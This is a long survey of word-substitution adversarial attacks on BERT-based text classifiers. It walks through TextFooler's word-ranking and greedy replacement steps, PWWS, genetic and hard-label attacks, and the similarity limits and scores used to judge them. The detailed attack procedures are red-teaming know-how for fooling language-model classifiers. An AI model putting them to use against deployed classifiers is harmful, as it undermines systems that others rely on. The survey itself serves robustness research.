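# Word-substitution attacks on pretrained language models and the role of semantic similarity limits

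## What a word-substitution attack is and how it is scored

A word-substitution attack replaces words in a text with supposed synonyms until a text classifier mislabels it. Researchers use these attacks to test whether a classifier responds to a text's meaning or to its particular words. This test works only if the replacements preserve the meaning, so most attacks set numerical limits on how much the new wording may differ from the old. Much of the disagreement in the field is about these limits.

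*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a software library for running attacks, gives the example "Perfect performance by the actor", from a film review. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, rates it positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the same classifier rates it negative with 100% confidence, though any human reader would still take it as praise.

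### BERT, vectors and cosine similarity

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. The first, pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the chosen pieces from the words on both sides, which needs no human labelling. The smaller of the two BERT versions, which attack papers usually target, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

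The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the network into a classifier. BERT receives each text with a special marker in front, and its last layer produces a list of 768 numbers for that marker, which serves as a summary of the text. Fine-tuning adds an output layer that converts this summary into a score for each class, then adjusts all the parameters on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked "positive" or "negative". The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The 99% in the example is such a score, and it doesn't guarantee that the model is right 99 times in 100, as the "spotless" sentence shows.

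A list of numbers that stands for a piece of language is a vector. Attacks use vectors of their own, usually from models other than the target, to check that a replacement is close to the original. A word vector stands for one vocabulary item and stays the same whatever the context. A sentence vector stands for a whole text: the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) presented in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, turns any English string into 512 numbers. To compare two vectors u and v, most attacks take the cosine of the angle between them:

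cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths, so that only direction counts. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and each length is 5, which gives 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Cer and colleagues preferred to convert the cosine into an angle, with similarity equal to 1 − arccos(cos(u, v))/π, because it worked slightly better on average. A cosine of 0.5 becomes 0.67 on this angular scale, so a similarity limit means little unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

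### The formal definition

Write F for the classifier, X for a text and X′ for the altered version. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced an attack named TextFooler, ask two things of an adversarial example:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X, X′) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that gives a pair of texts a similarity score, and ε is the lowest score the attack allows. The first condition requires the prediction to change. The second is needed because an attack could otherwise meet the first simply by changing the text's meaning, for example by replacing "perfect" with "dreadful", which would correctly switch the classifier's prediction to negative. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses the correct label in place of F(X). The two versions are equivalent when the attack starts from texts that the model classifies correctly, as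 is normal practice.

Jin and colleagues call any text that meets both conditions a "valid" adversarial example. But Sim is calculated by a formula, and neither condition requires a person to check that the meaning survived. It is safer to reserve "valid" for altered texts that fool the model and that human readers judge to mean the same as the original. Whether the formula selects the same texts as human readers has to be tested.

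### Why text needs constraints that images do not

The idea of an adversarial example came from image recognition, where the second condition is much easier to meet because an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in TextAttack's documentation, gives the well-known example of a photograph of a pig. Adding a little carefully chosen noise makes the classifier label it an airliner, though the two pictures look the same to a person. In text, even the smallest possible edit swaps, adds or drops a character, and anyone who compares the two versions can find it.

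The requirement therefore has to be that the two texts are similar in some respect, rather than indistinguishable, and someone must choose which respect. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a second paper by many of the researchers behind the library, sorts the constraints into four kinds. It illustrates each with a change that violates it in Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

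The altered text can be held to four constraints, illustrated here with changes to "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The first is that the meaning must stay the same. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" changes only one word and is still grammatical, but it means something different. The second is grammar, which "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" breaks while keeping the meaning. The third is overlap, which limits how many characters may differ, and "Shall I conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" changes too many. The fourth is non-suspicion, which requires that the text not look tampered with. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but a reader who knows any Shakespeare will suspect that someone has changed it.

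Which of these four requirements matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone sharing an illegal copy of a book doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers know about the deception. Word-substitution attacks are supposed to meet all four requirements, and occasionally they come close. In one example from Morris and colleagues, BERT classifies "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative but switches to positive when "film" becomes "films", although a strict reader could object to the plural.

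Meaning is special among the four because it justifies the claim that the model is wrong. If the text still means the same thing, the correct label should stay the same. Morris and colleagues describe an unusual exception, a hypothetical classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A more common problem is that a small change in meaning alters the correct label without anyone noticing. In an example from Jin and colleagues' error analysis, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. It does not imply that a girl is running, so if an attack replaces the second "kid" with "girl", a classifier that changes its answer is correct.

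### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find X′ depends on how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box setting, the attacker has the model's internals, including its gradients, which measure how the output would change if the input changed slightly. The attacker can use these internals to work out which words matter. Jin and colleagues use a black-box setting, in which the attacker does not know the architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and see the predicted class with its scores.

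The attacker can use the model's scores to find useful replacements even before the prediction changes. For example, if one replacement lowers the score for "positive" from 99% to 70%, the attacker can keep it and move on to the next word.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) defines the hard-label setting as one where the attacker sees only the predicted class, without confidence scores. The attacker therefore can't detect a drop in confidence from 99% to 70%. Many hard-label attacks instead start with a text altered so heavily that the model already misclassifies it, then bring it closer to the original while keeping the prediction wrong. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider the hard-label setting more practical because most real-world interfaces to models return no confidence scores. They and others call the setting with scores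 "soft-label" rather than "black-box", since both settings are black-box.

Results from the two settings can differ greatly. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used only the predicted class and at most 100 queries per text, and it fooled BERT on 9.7% of Yelp reviews. The earlier attack by Jin and colleagues used the model's scores, averaged 827 queries per review, and fooled BERT on about 93%, going by their accuracy figures. Access explains only part of the difference, because the earlier attack also changed 13.9% of the words, compared with 1.0% for *PivotAttack*. Even so, readers can learn very little about a model from a success rate unless the attacker's access and query budget are reported with it.

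### The datasets

Six collections of English texts come up again and again. The lengths below are the averages that Jin and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news item: world, sports, business, science and technology | 4 | 43 |
| IMDB | Full film review, positive or negative | 2 | 215 |
| Yelp | User review, positive or negative | 2 | 152 |
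| MR | One-sentence film review, positive or negative | 2 | 20 |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences, the first an image caption | 3 | 8 |
| MNLI | The same, with first sentences from nine sources of written and spoken English | 3 | 11 |

SNLI and MNLI test textual entailment. The model must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reports that SNLI's 570,000 pairs came from crowd workers, who saw a caption and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. The very short lengths in the table probably count only the hypothesis, which is the sentence Jin and colleagues alter in their printed examples. Liang and colleagues give a length of 20 words for SNLI. By either count, an attack has few words to change, and a single loose synonym can change the correct answer, as the "girl" example shows.

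Attackers usually test on a random sample of 1,000 texts rather than a whole test set. The datasets have remained in use longer than the models of 2019. In 2026, Liang and colleagues used all of them except AG News and IMDB, and their targets included the newer language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The attack targets only those texts, since the model already misclassifies the rest. The attack success rate is the share of these attempts that produce a misclassified text within the attack's limits. After-attack accuracy is the share of all test texts, including those the model misclassified before the attack, that it classifies correctly afterward.

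The second and third of these have different denominators, which makes them easy to confuse, but one follows from the other. Let there be N texts, with clean accuracy A and attack success rate S. The model gets A × N texts right. The attack fools it on S × A × N of them, which leaves A × N − S × A × N = A × (1 − S) × N. Divide by N:

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

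TextAttack's documentation page includes a small example run. The attack misspelled words and the target was an older kind of network, but the scores are calculated the same way. The model classified 157 of 200 film-review sentences correctly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The attack fooled it on 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of 200 correct, an accuracy under attack of 14.5%, which is the clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate: 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) ≈ 0.145.

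The formula also converts between accuracies and success rates, so papers that report different scores can be compared. Jin and colleagues report that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%. This gives a success rate of 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6%, the figure Morris and colleagues report for the same attack and dataset. Small mismatches sometimes occur. For BERT on AG News, Li and colleagues report 94.5% clean accuracy and a 79.6% success rate, which imply an after-attack accuracy of 19.3%, but they report 19.1%. The formula is exact only when every score comes from the same texts, and the most likely reason for the mismatch is that they measured clean accuracy on the full test set but ran the attack on a sample.

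Papers usually also report the perturbed-word percentage, which is the number of positions where X and X′ differ divided by the length of the text. In "Perfect performance by the actor", one word in five changed, so the percentage is 20%. These percentages can mislead when compared across datasets with different text lengths. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues changed 16.7% of the words on MR and only 6.1% on IMDB, but at the average text lengths that is about three words on MR and thirteen on IMDB.

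None of these scores measures whether the meaning survived. A replacement that passes the attack's own limits counts as a success, even if it reads badly, so the first question is how strict those limits should be. Lowering ε can only enlarge the pool of permitted texts, so with a thorough enough search, after-attack accuracy will fall as the limit loosens, even though the model hasn't changed. Very loose limits may allow "dreadful" to replace "perfect", while very strict ones allow almost no replacements and make any classifier look robust. For this reason, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same attack. Jin and colleagues took their results as evidence that BERT is easy to fool, while Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran TextFooler and three other attacks on BERT and attributed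 the attacks' success to lenient limits.

An attack can stray from the original meaning by choosing a poor synonym for one word or passable synonyms for many. It is not obvious whether limiting the closeness of each replacement or the number of replacements matters more. Published averages are little help because the two move together. Jin and colleagues fitted a straight line between perturbed-word percentage and sentence similarity and got R² values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment (1 would be a perfect fit), with similarity falling as more words changed. To separate the two, an experiment has to hold one fixed and vary the other.

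## How an attack chooses which words to replace and with what

An attack's design affects how many words it changes and how close each replacement is to the original. The design has two parts, a source of candidate words and a search method for choosing which positions to try and which candidates to keep. TextFooler, which many later papers use as a baseline, has a simple version of each.

### TextFooler step by step

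TextFooler begins by working out which words the target model relies on. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text, and records how far the score for the correct class falls. Write F_Y for that score and X∖w for the text X without the word w. The importance of w is then

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Sometimes the deletion alone is enough to change the prediction to another class, Z. In that case Jin and colleagues add the rise in the score for Z:

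I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two classes, the scores add up to 1, so the rise in one equals the fall in the other, and the second formula gives twice the value of the first. This moves the words that the prediction depends on towards the top of the list.

The attack sorts the words by importance and removes stop words, which are function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to wreck the grammar. It then goes down the list and does the following for each word:

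1. It finds the 50 words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the original word's vector, leaving out any below a minimum.
2. It discards candidates that a tagging program assigns to a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, compares the result with the unaltered text using the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards candidates that take the similarity below the limit ε.
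4. It submits the surviving versions to the target model. If any of them changes the prediction, the attack keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's score the most and goes on to the next word.

A search like this is called greedy because it takes the best option at each step and never undoes a choice. Trying every combination would take too many queries. Four replaceable words with 50 candidates each allow 51⁴ versions of a text, about 6.8 million, while the greedy search needs at most 200 queries for the same four words, plus one for each deletion. The greedy search can, however, miss a combination that would have worked, so when TextFooler fails on a text, an adversarial example may still exist within the same limits.

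### A short example

Jin and colleagues print the sentence "their computer animated faces are very expressive", from a film review, together with what TextFooler made of it. They don't give the steps in between, so the scores here are hypothetical. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.95, and that deleting words has these effects:

| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
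|---|---|---|
| expressive | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| faces | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| animated | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| computer | 0.93 | 0.02 |

The other three words are stop words. The attack starts with "expressive", whose removal alone changes the prediction. Suppose that "affective" passes all the checks and lowers the score to 0.60, further than any other candidate. The prediction is still positive, so the attack keeps "affective" and moves on to "faces". Replacing "faces" with "face" lowers the score to 0.45, which makes the prediction negative, so the attack stops. The output has two of its seven words changed and reads "their computer animated face are very affective", the sentence that Jin and colleagues report.

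The altered review contains an agreement error, "face are", which a part-of-speech filter can't catch because singular and plural forms are both nouns. "Affective" means "relating to emotion", which is near what the reviewer meant but hardly a synonym. The sentence-level check still helps somewhat. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, the attack replaced "expressive" with "diction".

### Results on BERT in 2019

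TextFooler had the following effect on BERT classifiers, with 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI (same sources as in training) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

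For Yelp, the running text of the paper has slightly different figures, 95.6% and 6.8%, which change nothing of substance.

A classifier that guessed at random would get about half of the film and restaurant reviews right, so accuracies near 10% mean that the attack found a misclassified version of almost every text it tried. BERT still held up better than the older kinds of network that Jin and colleagues tested. On MR, accuracy fell to 2.8% for a convolutional network and 3.1% for an LSTM (a network that reads a text word by word). On IMDB, it fell to 0.0% and 0.3% for the same two networks.

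AG News needed the most editing. The attack replaced 22% of the words, or nine or ten in an average 43-word text. On SNLI, one or two words were enough. The ranking step matters a great deal, since the attack lost most of its effectiveness when Jin and colleagues chose the positions at random. On another dataset, of genuine and fake news articles, they could easily make the model call a genuine article fake, but the reverse was much harder, so an average can hide a large difference between classes.

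### Where the candidates come from

TextFooler takes its candidate replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. Ordinary word vectors are learned from the contexts in which words appear, so "good" ends up close to "bad" because people use both in similar sentences. Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors to bring known synonyms closer together and move known antonyms apart. Other attacks take their candidates from a dictionary or a language model.

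The dictionary approach belongs to an attack called PWWS (probability weighted word saliency). Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each meaning. For every word in a text, PWWS tries all the WordNet synonyms and notes the one that lowers the correct class's score the most. Call that fall ΔP. It also measures the word's saliency S, which is the fall in the score when an "unknown word" marker stands in the word's place. It then makes the replacements in descending order of

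H = softmax(S) × ΔP

until the prediction changes. The softmax function turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. So a word comes early if the model relies on it and it also has a damaging synonym, whereas TextFooler ranks words before it knows whether any replacement will do harm.

PWWS has no similarity check. It even swaps the name of a place or person for the most frequent name of the same type that doesn't occur in texts of the correct class. Ren and colleagues consider this a slight change in meaning, but that is hard to accept for news items, where names are a good part of the content.

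The PWWS experiments help separate the effect of synonym choice from that of replacement order, because every method compared used WordNet synonyms. The target was a convolutional network with 86.6% clean accuracy on IMDB. Replacing words with random synonyms lowered its accuracy to 45.4%. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, working from the first word to the last, lowered it to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Using the PWWS order instead lowered it to 5.5% and changed only 3.8%. Random synonyms alone therefore caused about half of the total drop in accuracy. Choosing the most damaging synonym accounted for most of the rest, and the PWWS order mainly reduced the number of words changed.

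*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used counter-fitted vectors a year before TextFooler, but with a genetic search. The attack keeps 60 altered versions of a text and improves them over at most 20 generations. To make a change, it picks a word at random, takes its 8 nearest neighbours, uses a language model to keep the 4 that best fit the surrounding words, and inserts the one that most raises the score of the wrong class. It then combines pairs of the most successful versions, taking each word at random from one of the two, and makes one more replacement in the result. In one film review, the attack changed "terrible acting" to "horrific acting" and "kids" to "youngsters", and an LSTM's prediction changed from negative to positive.

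The genetic attack fooled that LSTM on 97% of IMDB reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. A greedy version with the same candidates succeeded on only 52%, changing 19%. If Alzantot and colleagues had used only the greedy search, nearly half of the reviews would have looked safe, although the candidates included replacements that worked for most of them.

### Candidates from a language model

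A lookup in WordNet or word vectors gives the same candidates for a word in every sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", an example from *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), such a lookup may suggest "broke" for "poor". *BAE* instead uses BERT to predict words that fit the sentence, which BERT learned to do in pre-training. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) had the same idea at about the same time in *BERT-ATTACK*.

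BAE and BERT-Attack differ in whether BERT's input includes the word being replaced. BAE replaces the word with a mask and takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions for the blank. BERT-Attack leaves the word in place and takes BERT's most likely predictions for that position. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the two the other way round, but the original papers are unambiguous. BERT-Attack does use a mask at an earlier stage, to measure the importance of each word, and this may be the source of the confusion.

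Masking a word hides it from BERT, so the replacement may fit the sentence but change its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that BERT may fill the gap in "the food was good" with "bad", which is fluent but reverses the review. They rely on a part-of-speech filter and a sentence-similarity check to remove such cases. Li and colleagues left the word visible because, with "cat" masked in "I like the cat", BERT would have no information favoring "cat" over "dog". This also saves time, since a single pass through BERT gives candidates for every position. But BERT can still suggest opposites, so for sentiment tasks BERT-Attack has to remove antonyms with a dictionary.

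An attack's output usually reads better when it chooses replacement words from context, as BAE does. From "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". BAE's output is grammatical, though "enough" is weaker praise than "many".

BAE's replacements were more fluent than TextFooler's but less effective against BERT on six of the seven datasets Garg and Ramakrishnan tested. On MR, BERT's accuracy was 44.1% under BAE's replacements and 30.7% under TextFooler's. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words BERT predicts as likely in context do little to disturb a classifier built on BERT. BAE beat TextFooler on all seven datasets only when it could also insert words, which made it more than a word-substitution attack. Jin and colleagues reported an accuracy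 of 11.5% for TextFooler on MR, compared with Garg and Ramakrishnan's 30.7%. The two papers trained separate classifiers and may have run TextFooler with different settings, so it is not safe to compare results across papers, even for the same attack and dataset.

Li and colleagues compared three of the attacks on BERT:

| Attack | Candidates | Yelp: accuracy left | Yelp: words changed | AG News: accuracy left | AG News: words changed |
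|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted neighbours | 31.0% | 10.1% | 51% | 16.9% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted neighbours | 6.6% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT predictions, word visible | 5.1% | 4.1% | 10.6% | 15.4% |

BERT-Attack did slightly more damage than TextFooler with far fewer changes, and on Yelp it needed 273 queries per text, compared with 743 for TextFooler and 6,137 for the genetic attack. The language model does not explain all of these differences. TextFooler and the genetic attack draw candidate words from the same source, but TextFooler considers 50 neighbours per word and the genetic attack only 8, which probably explains much of the gap between them. The three attacks also apply different similarity limits, so a fair test of candidate sources would need to keep everything else the same.

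### What the candidate sets contain

The papers that introduce these attacks all describe the candidates as synonyms, or as words that preserve the meaning. Chiang and Lee checked this claim, starting with PWWS, which should do best because it takes its candidates from WordNet's sets of synonyms.

Most common words have several meanings, and PWWS pools the WordNet synonyms of all of them, even the meanings that don't fit the sentence. In a review that ends "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that meaning is "commend". But WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate" for a second meaning, to push for something, so PWWS may well produce "I highly urge it".

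Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news items in which PWWS had fooled BERT by replacing a total of 26,600 words. Of the replacements, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the right sense (the one used in the text), and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. In one item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist analysing a politician's blood. An appendix to their paper gives somewhat different shares for the same attack: 16.2% right-sense synonyms, 73.2% wrong-sense synonyms and 6.7% outside every category.

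For the other sources, they took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and generated 30 candidates for each. These are the average numbers of each kind among the 30:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted neighbours | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
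| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

For most words, then, the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours contain no right-sense synonym. The BERT figures slightly support Li and colleagues, because leaving the word visible nearly doubles the number of right-sense synonyms, but that number is very small to begin with. For "team" in a headline about a private space team, the counter-fitted list included "squad" but also "equipment", "computers", "appliance" and "chore".

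The attack's checks are supposed to remove bad candidates. Chiang and Lee also classified the replacements that TextFooler finally made against BERT on AG News. Right-sense synonyms made up 0.7% of the counter-fitted candidates and 0.8% of the final replacements, while words in none of the categories made up 90.7% and 90.9%. The checks may remove some unsuitable words, but if so, the search offsets this by favoring the unsuitable words that remain, perhaps because they disturb the classifier most. For example, the headline fragment "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date" became "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline".

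These figures probably undercount the acceptable replacements, though, because a word can suit a sentence without being a synonym in WordNet. BAE replaced "perfect service" with "outstanding service" in a restaurant review, and few readers would say that this changed the reviewer's opinion. Chiang and Lee argue that a word that isn't a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. This seems right for most of the examples they print, but they did not ask people to judge the large "none of these" group. Their split between right and wrong senses also depends on a program that guesses which meaning a word has in its sentence, and any wrong guess misclassifies a replacement.

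The standard can also be too generous. "Commend" in "I highly commend it" counts as a right-sense replacement, but hardly anyone would write that sentence. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a synonym may not fit the words around it, and treat a WordNet match as a minimum requirement. Even with a generous allowance for both kinds of error, finding only one right-sense synonym in 136 candidates makes it hard to call the candidates synonyms.

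### What newer attacks have changed

Attacks published in 2026 still take their candidate words from largely the same sources as earlier attacks. Most of the new work is on the search, particularly for hard-label attacks with a limited number of queries.

LBA, the hard-label attack by Guo and colleagues, has no scores from which to compute a word's importance, so it replaces random words with random synonyms until the prediction is wrong. It then restores some of the original words and repeatedly proposes a different synonym at one of the changed positions. Before querying the model, it estimates how promising each proposal is from how often changes at that position have coincided with a wrong prediction and from a quality score that combines the share of words changed, sentence similarity, grammar and fluency. It tests the promising proposals and occasionally a less promising one, which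 lets it escape dead ends that would trap a greedy search. The method adapts Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution too complicated to sample directly.

On Yelp, with a limit of 200 queries per review, LBA fooled BERT on 97.1% of the reviews and changed 8.2% of the words. TextFooler fooled it on only 32.2% with the same limit, even though it had access to the scores. The limit explains most of this gap. An average Yelp review has 152 words, so TextFooler uses about three quarters of its queries on deletions before it replaces any words.

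LBA's 97.1% success rate comes from its starting procedure more than from its search. Guo and colleagues gave all the hard-label attacks in their comparison the same random starting procedure, and all of them had the same success rate, because each begins from a text that the model already misclassifies. Random synonyms are enough to fool BERT on nearly every Yelp review if there is no limit on how many words can change. The search then brings the text closer to the original. After 200 queries, an older attack that refines the text with a genetic algorithm still had 34.2% of the words changed. A hard-label success rate without a limit on the number of changes is therefore a poor measure of an attack's quality.

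In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) looked for the best sequence of three from seven existing hard-label attacks, reasoning that different attacks succeed on different texts. If one attack fails, or its output breaks the limits, the next starts again from the original text with whatever remains of a 1,000-query budget. They chose the sequence with a genetic algorithm that aimed for a high success rate and few changed words on 100 film reviews. The algorithm could test about 300 sequences, so they could have tried all 210 possible ones (7 × 6 × 5) instead. The winning sequence combines different sources of replacement words as well as different search methods, since its second attack, VIWHard, gets its replacements from a masked language model.

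The gain over the best single attack was modest against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The success rate rose from 73.9% to 75.1% on Yelp and from 55.6% to 61.2% on Yahoo, a dataset of questions sorted by topic. These attacks could change at most a tenth of the words and had to keep sentence similarity high. The limits in use in 2026 still let through unnatural phrases. One output that met every condition begins "smoothly speaking we 're in all of me territory again".

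In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) returned to the genetic search of 2018 and to attacks that use the model's scores. Their attack, GAversary, also uses the counter-fitted vectors, but it estimates a vector for the target word's position from up to four words on either side, then looks for the words nearest to that vector. In the best case it lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE lowered it to 27.6%. GAversary also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE, and it applies neither a part-of-speech filter nor a similarity limit.

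Singh and colleagues expected the context to give more plausible replacements. But counter-fitting helps by placing a word near its synonyms, and GAversary loses this benefit because it never looks up the word it is replacing. Like a masked language model, it can suggest "bad" in place of "good" because both fit the same gap, but GAversary has no later check to remove the wrong word.

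## How semantic similarity limits are defined and applied

Attacks can require a minimum similarity at two levels. The word-level threshold is the minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement. The sentence-level threshold is the minimum similarity between the encodings of the original and altered texts. The same threshold value can be strict in one attack and lenient in another, because attacks differ in the vectors they use, the scale of the score and the texts they compare.

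### Counter-fitting

A word-level threshold is useful only if a high cosine means that two words are synonyms, and with ordinary word vectors it often doesn't. In GloVe, a widely used set of vectors learned from web text, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "west", "north" and "south", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, set out to fix this for dialogue systems, not for attacks. A program that looks for restaurants has to know that "pricey" means the same as "expensive" and that "cheaper" does not. Their method takes finished word vectors, a list of synonym pairs and a list of antonym pairs, and moves the vectors so as to make a total penalty as small as possible. Write a and b for the original vectors of two words, and a′ and b′ for the adjusted ones. With the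 settings that Mrkšić and colleagues chose, each pair adds one of these penalties:

synonym pair: 1 − cos(a′, b′)

antonym pair: max(0, cos(a′, b′))

pair of original neighbours: max(0, cos(a, b) − cos(a′, b′))

The synonym penalty pulls synonyms together until their vectors point the same way, while the antonym penalty pushes antonyms apart only until their vectors are at right angles. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.7, the pair adds 0.7 to the total penalty, and it adds nothing once the cosine reaches zero.

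The last penalty preserves the original space by discouraging words whose original cosine was at least 0.8 from moving apart. It does not penalise them for moving closer. If the cosine between two neighbours falls from 0.85 to 0.75, they add 0.10 to the penalty. Without this term, a word that moved towards its synonym would move away from its old neighbours, and the information that the vectors had captured from large amounts of text would be lost. The three penalties have equal weight, and the adjustment takes less than two minutes on a laptop.

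After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "east" are "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and those of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The results for "British" are less convincing because its neighbours include not only "Brits" but also "London" and "BBC", which can't replace it in a sentence.

The size of the lists helps explain such misses. Mrkšić and colleagues had 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. That is an average of 0.83 listed synonyms per word, and at least one word in six has none. The preservation term also spreads the effect to unlisted words. Of the 17 word pairs with the worst errors in one set of original vectors, counter-fitting corrected eight, and five of those eight were on neither list. But an attack that takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours will still collect mostly words that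 aren't listed as its synonyms, which is consistent with the very low synonym counts Chiang and Lee found.

Mrkšić and colleagues tested the counter-fitted vectors on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Counter-fitting raised the rank correlation with those ratings, where 1 means the same order, from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram-SL999, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases. The 0.74 is close to a typical individual rater's correlation with the overall ratings, which is 0.78. Jin and colleagues chose counter-fitted vectors for TextFooler because of their performance on this test.

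Most of the gain, however, came from the antonyms. For Paragram, a list of WordNet antonyms accounted for all of it, while adding only synonyms from a paraphrase database lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.68. According to the comments in TextAttack's version of TextFooler, its vectors are counter-fitted Paragram vectors, so they are probably better at separating "cheap" from "expensive" than at distinguishing true synonyms from merely related words.

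*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced Attract-Repel as a successor to counter-fitting (2016). Counter-fitting pulls a pair of synonyms together regardless of where other words lie, whereas Attract-Repel moves them only if another word in the same training batch is too close by comparison. TextFooler and the attacks modelled on it still use counter-fitting.

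### The word-level threshold

Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler requires a cosine of at least 0.7 between a candidate and the original word, which they describe as a balance between variety and closeness. TextAttack's developers examined the released program, ran tests, and concluded that it actually uses 0.5, so 0.5 is the safer figure for anything the program produced. Morris and colleagues, Hauser and colleagues, and Chiang and Lee all use 0.5, though 0.7 still appears in some later papers. A minimum of 0.7 allows a replacement's vector to lie up to 45.6° from the original, and 0.5 allows up to 60°.

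Raising the threshold sharply reduces the number of candidate substitutes. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) counted neighbours in the counter-fitted space, which they report has 65,713 entries. At a minimum cosine of 0.9, words have 0.72 neighbours on average, or 2.63 among words with at least one. The ratio of these averages implies that only about 27% of the vocabulary has any neighbour. The share may differ in running text, where common words make up most of the total, but a limit of 0.9 still makes many words impossible to replace.

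The genetic attack limits the distance between vectors instead of the cosine. Morris and colleagues show how to convert one into the other when both vectors have length 1, as counter-fitted vectors usually do:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² − 2(u · v) + ‖v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

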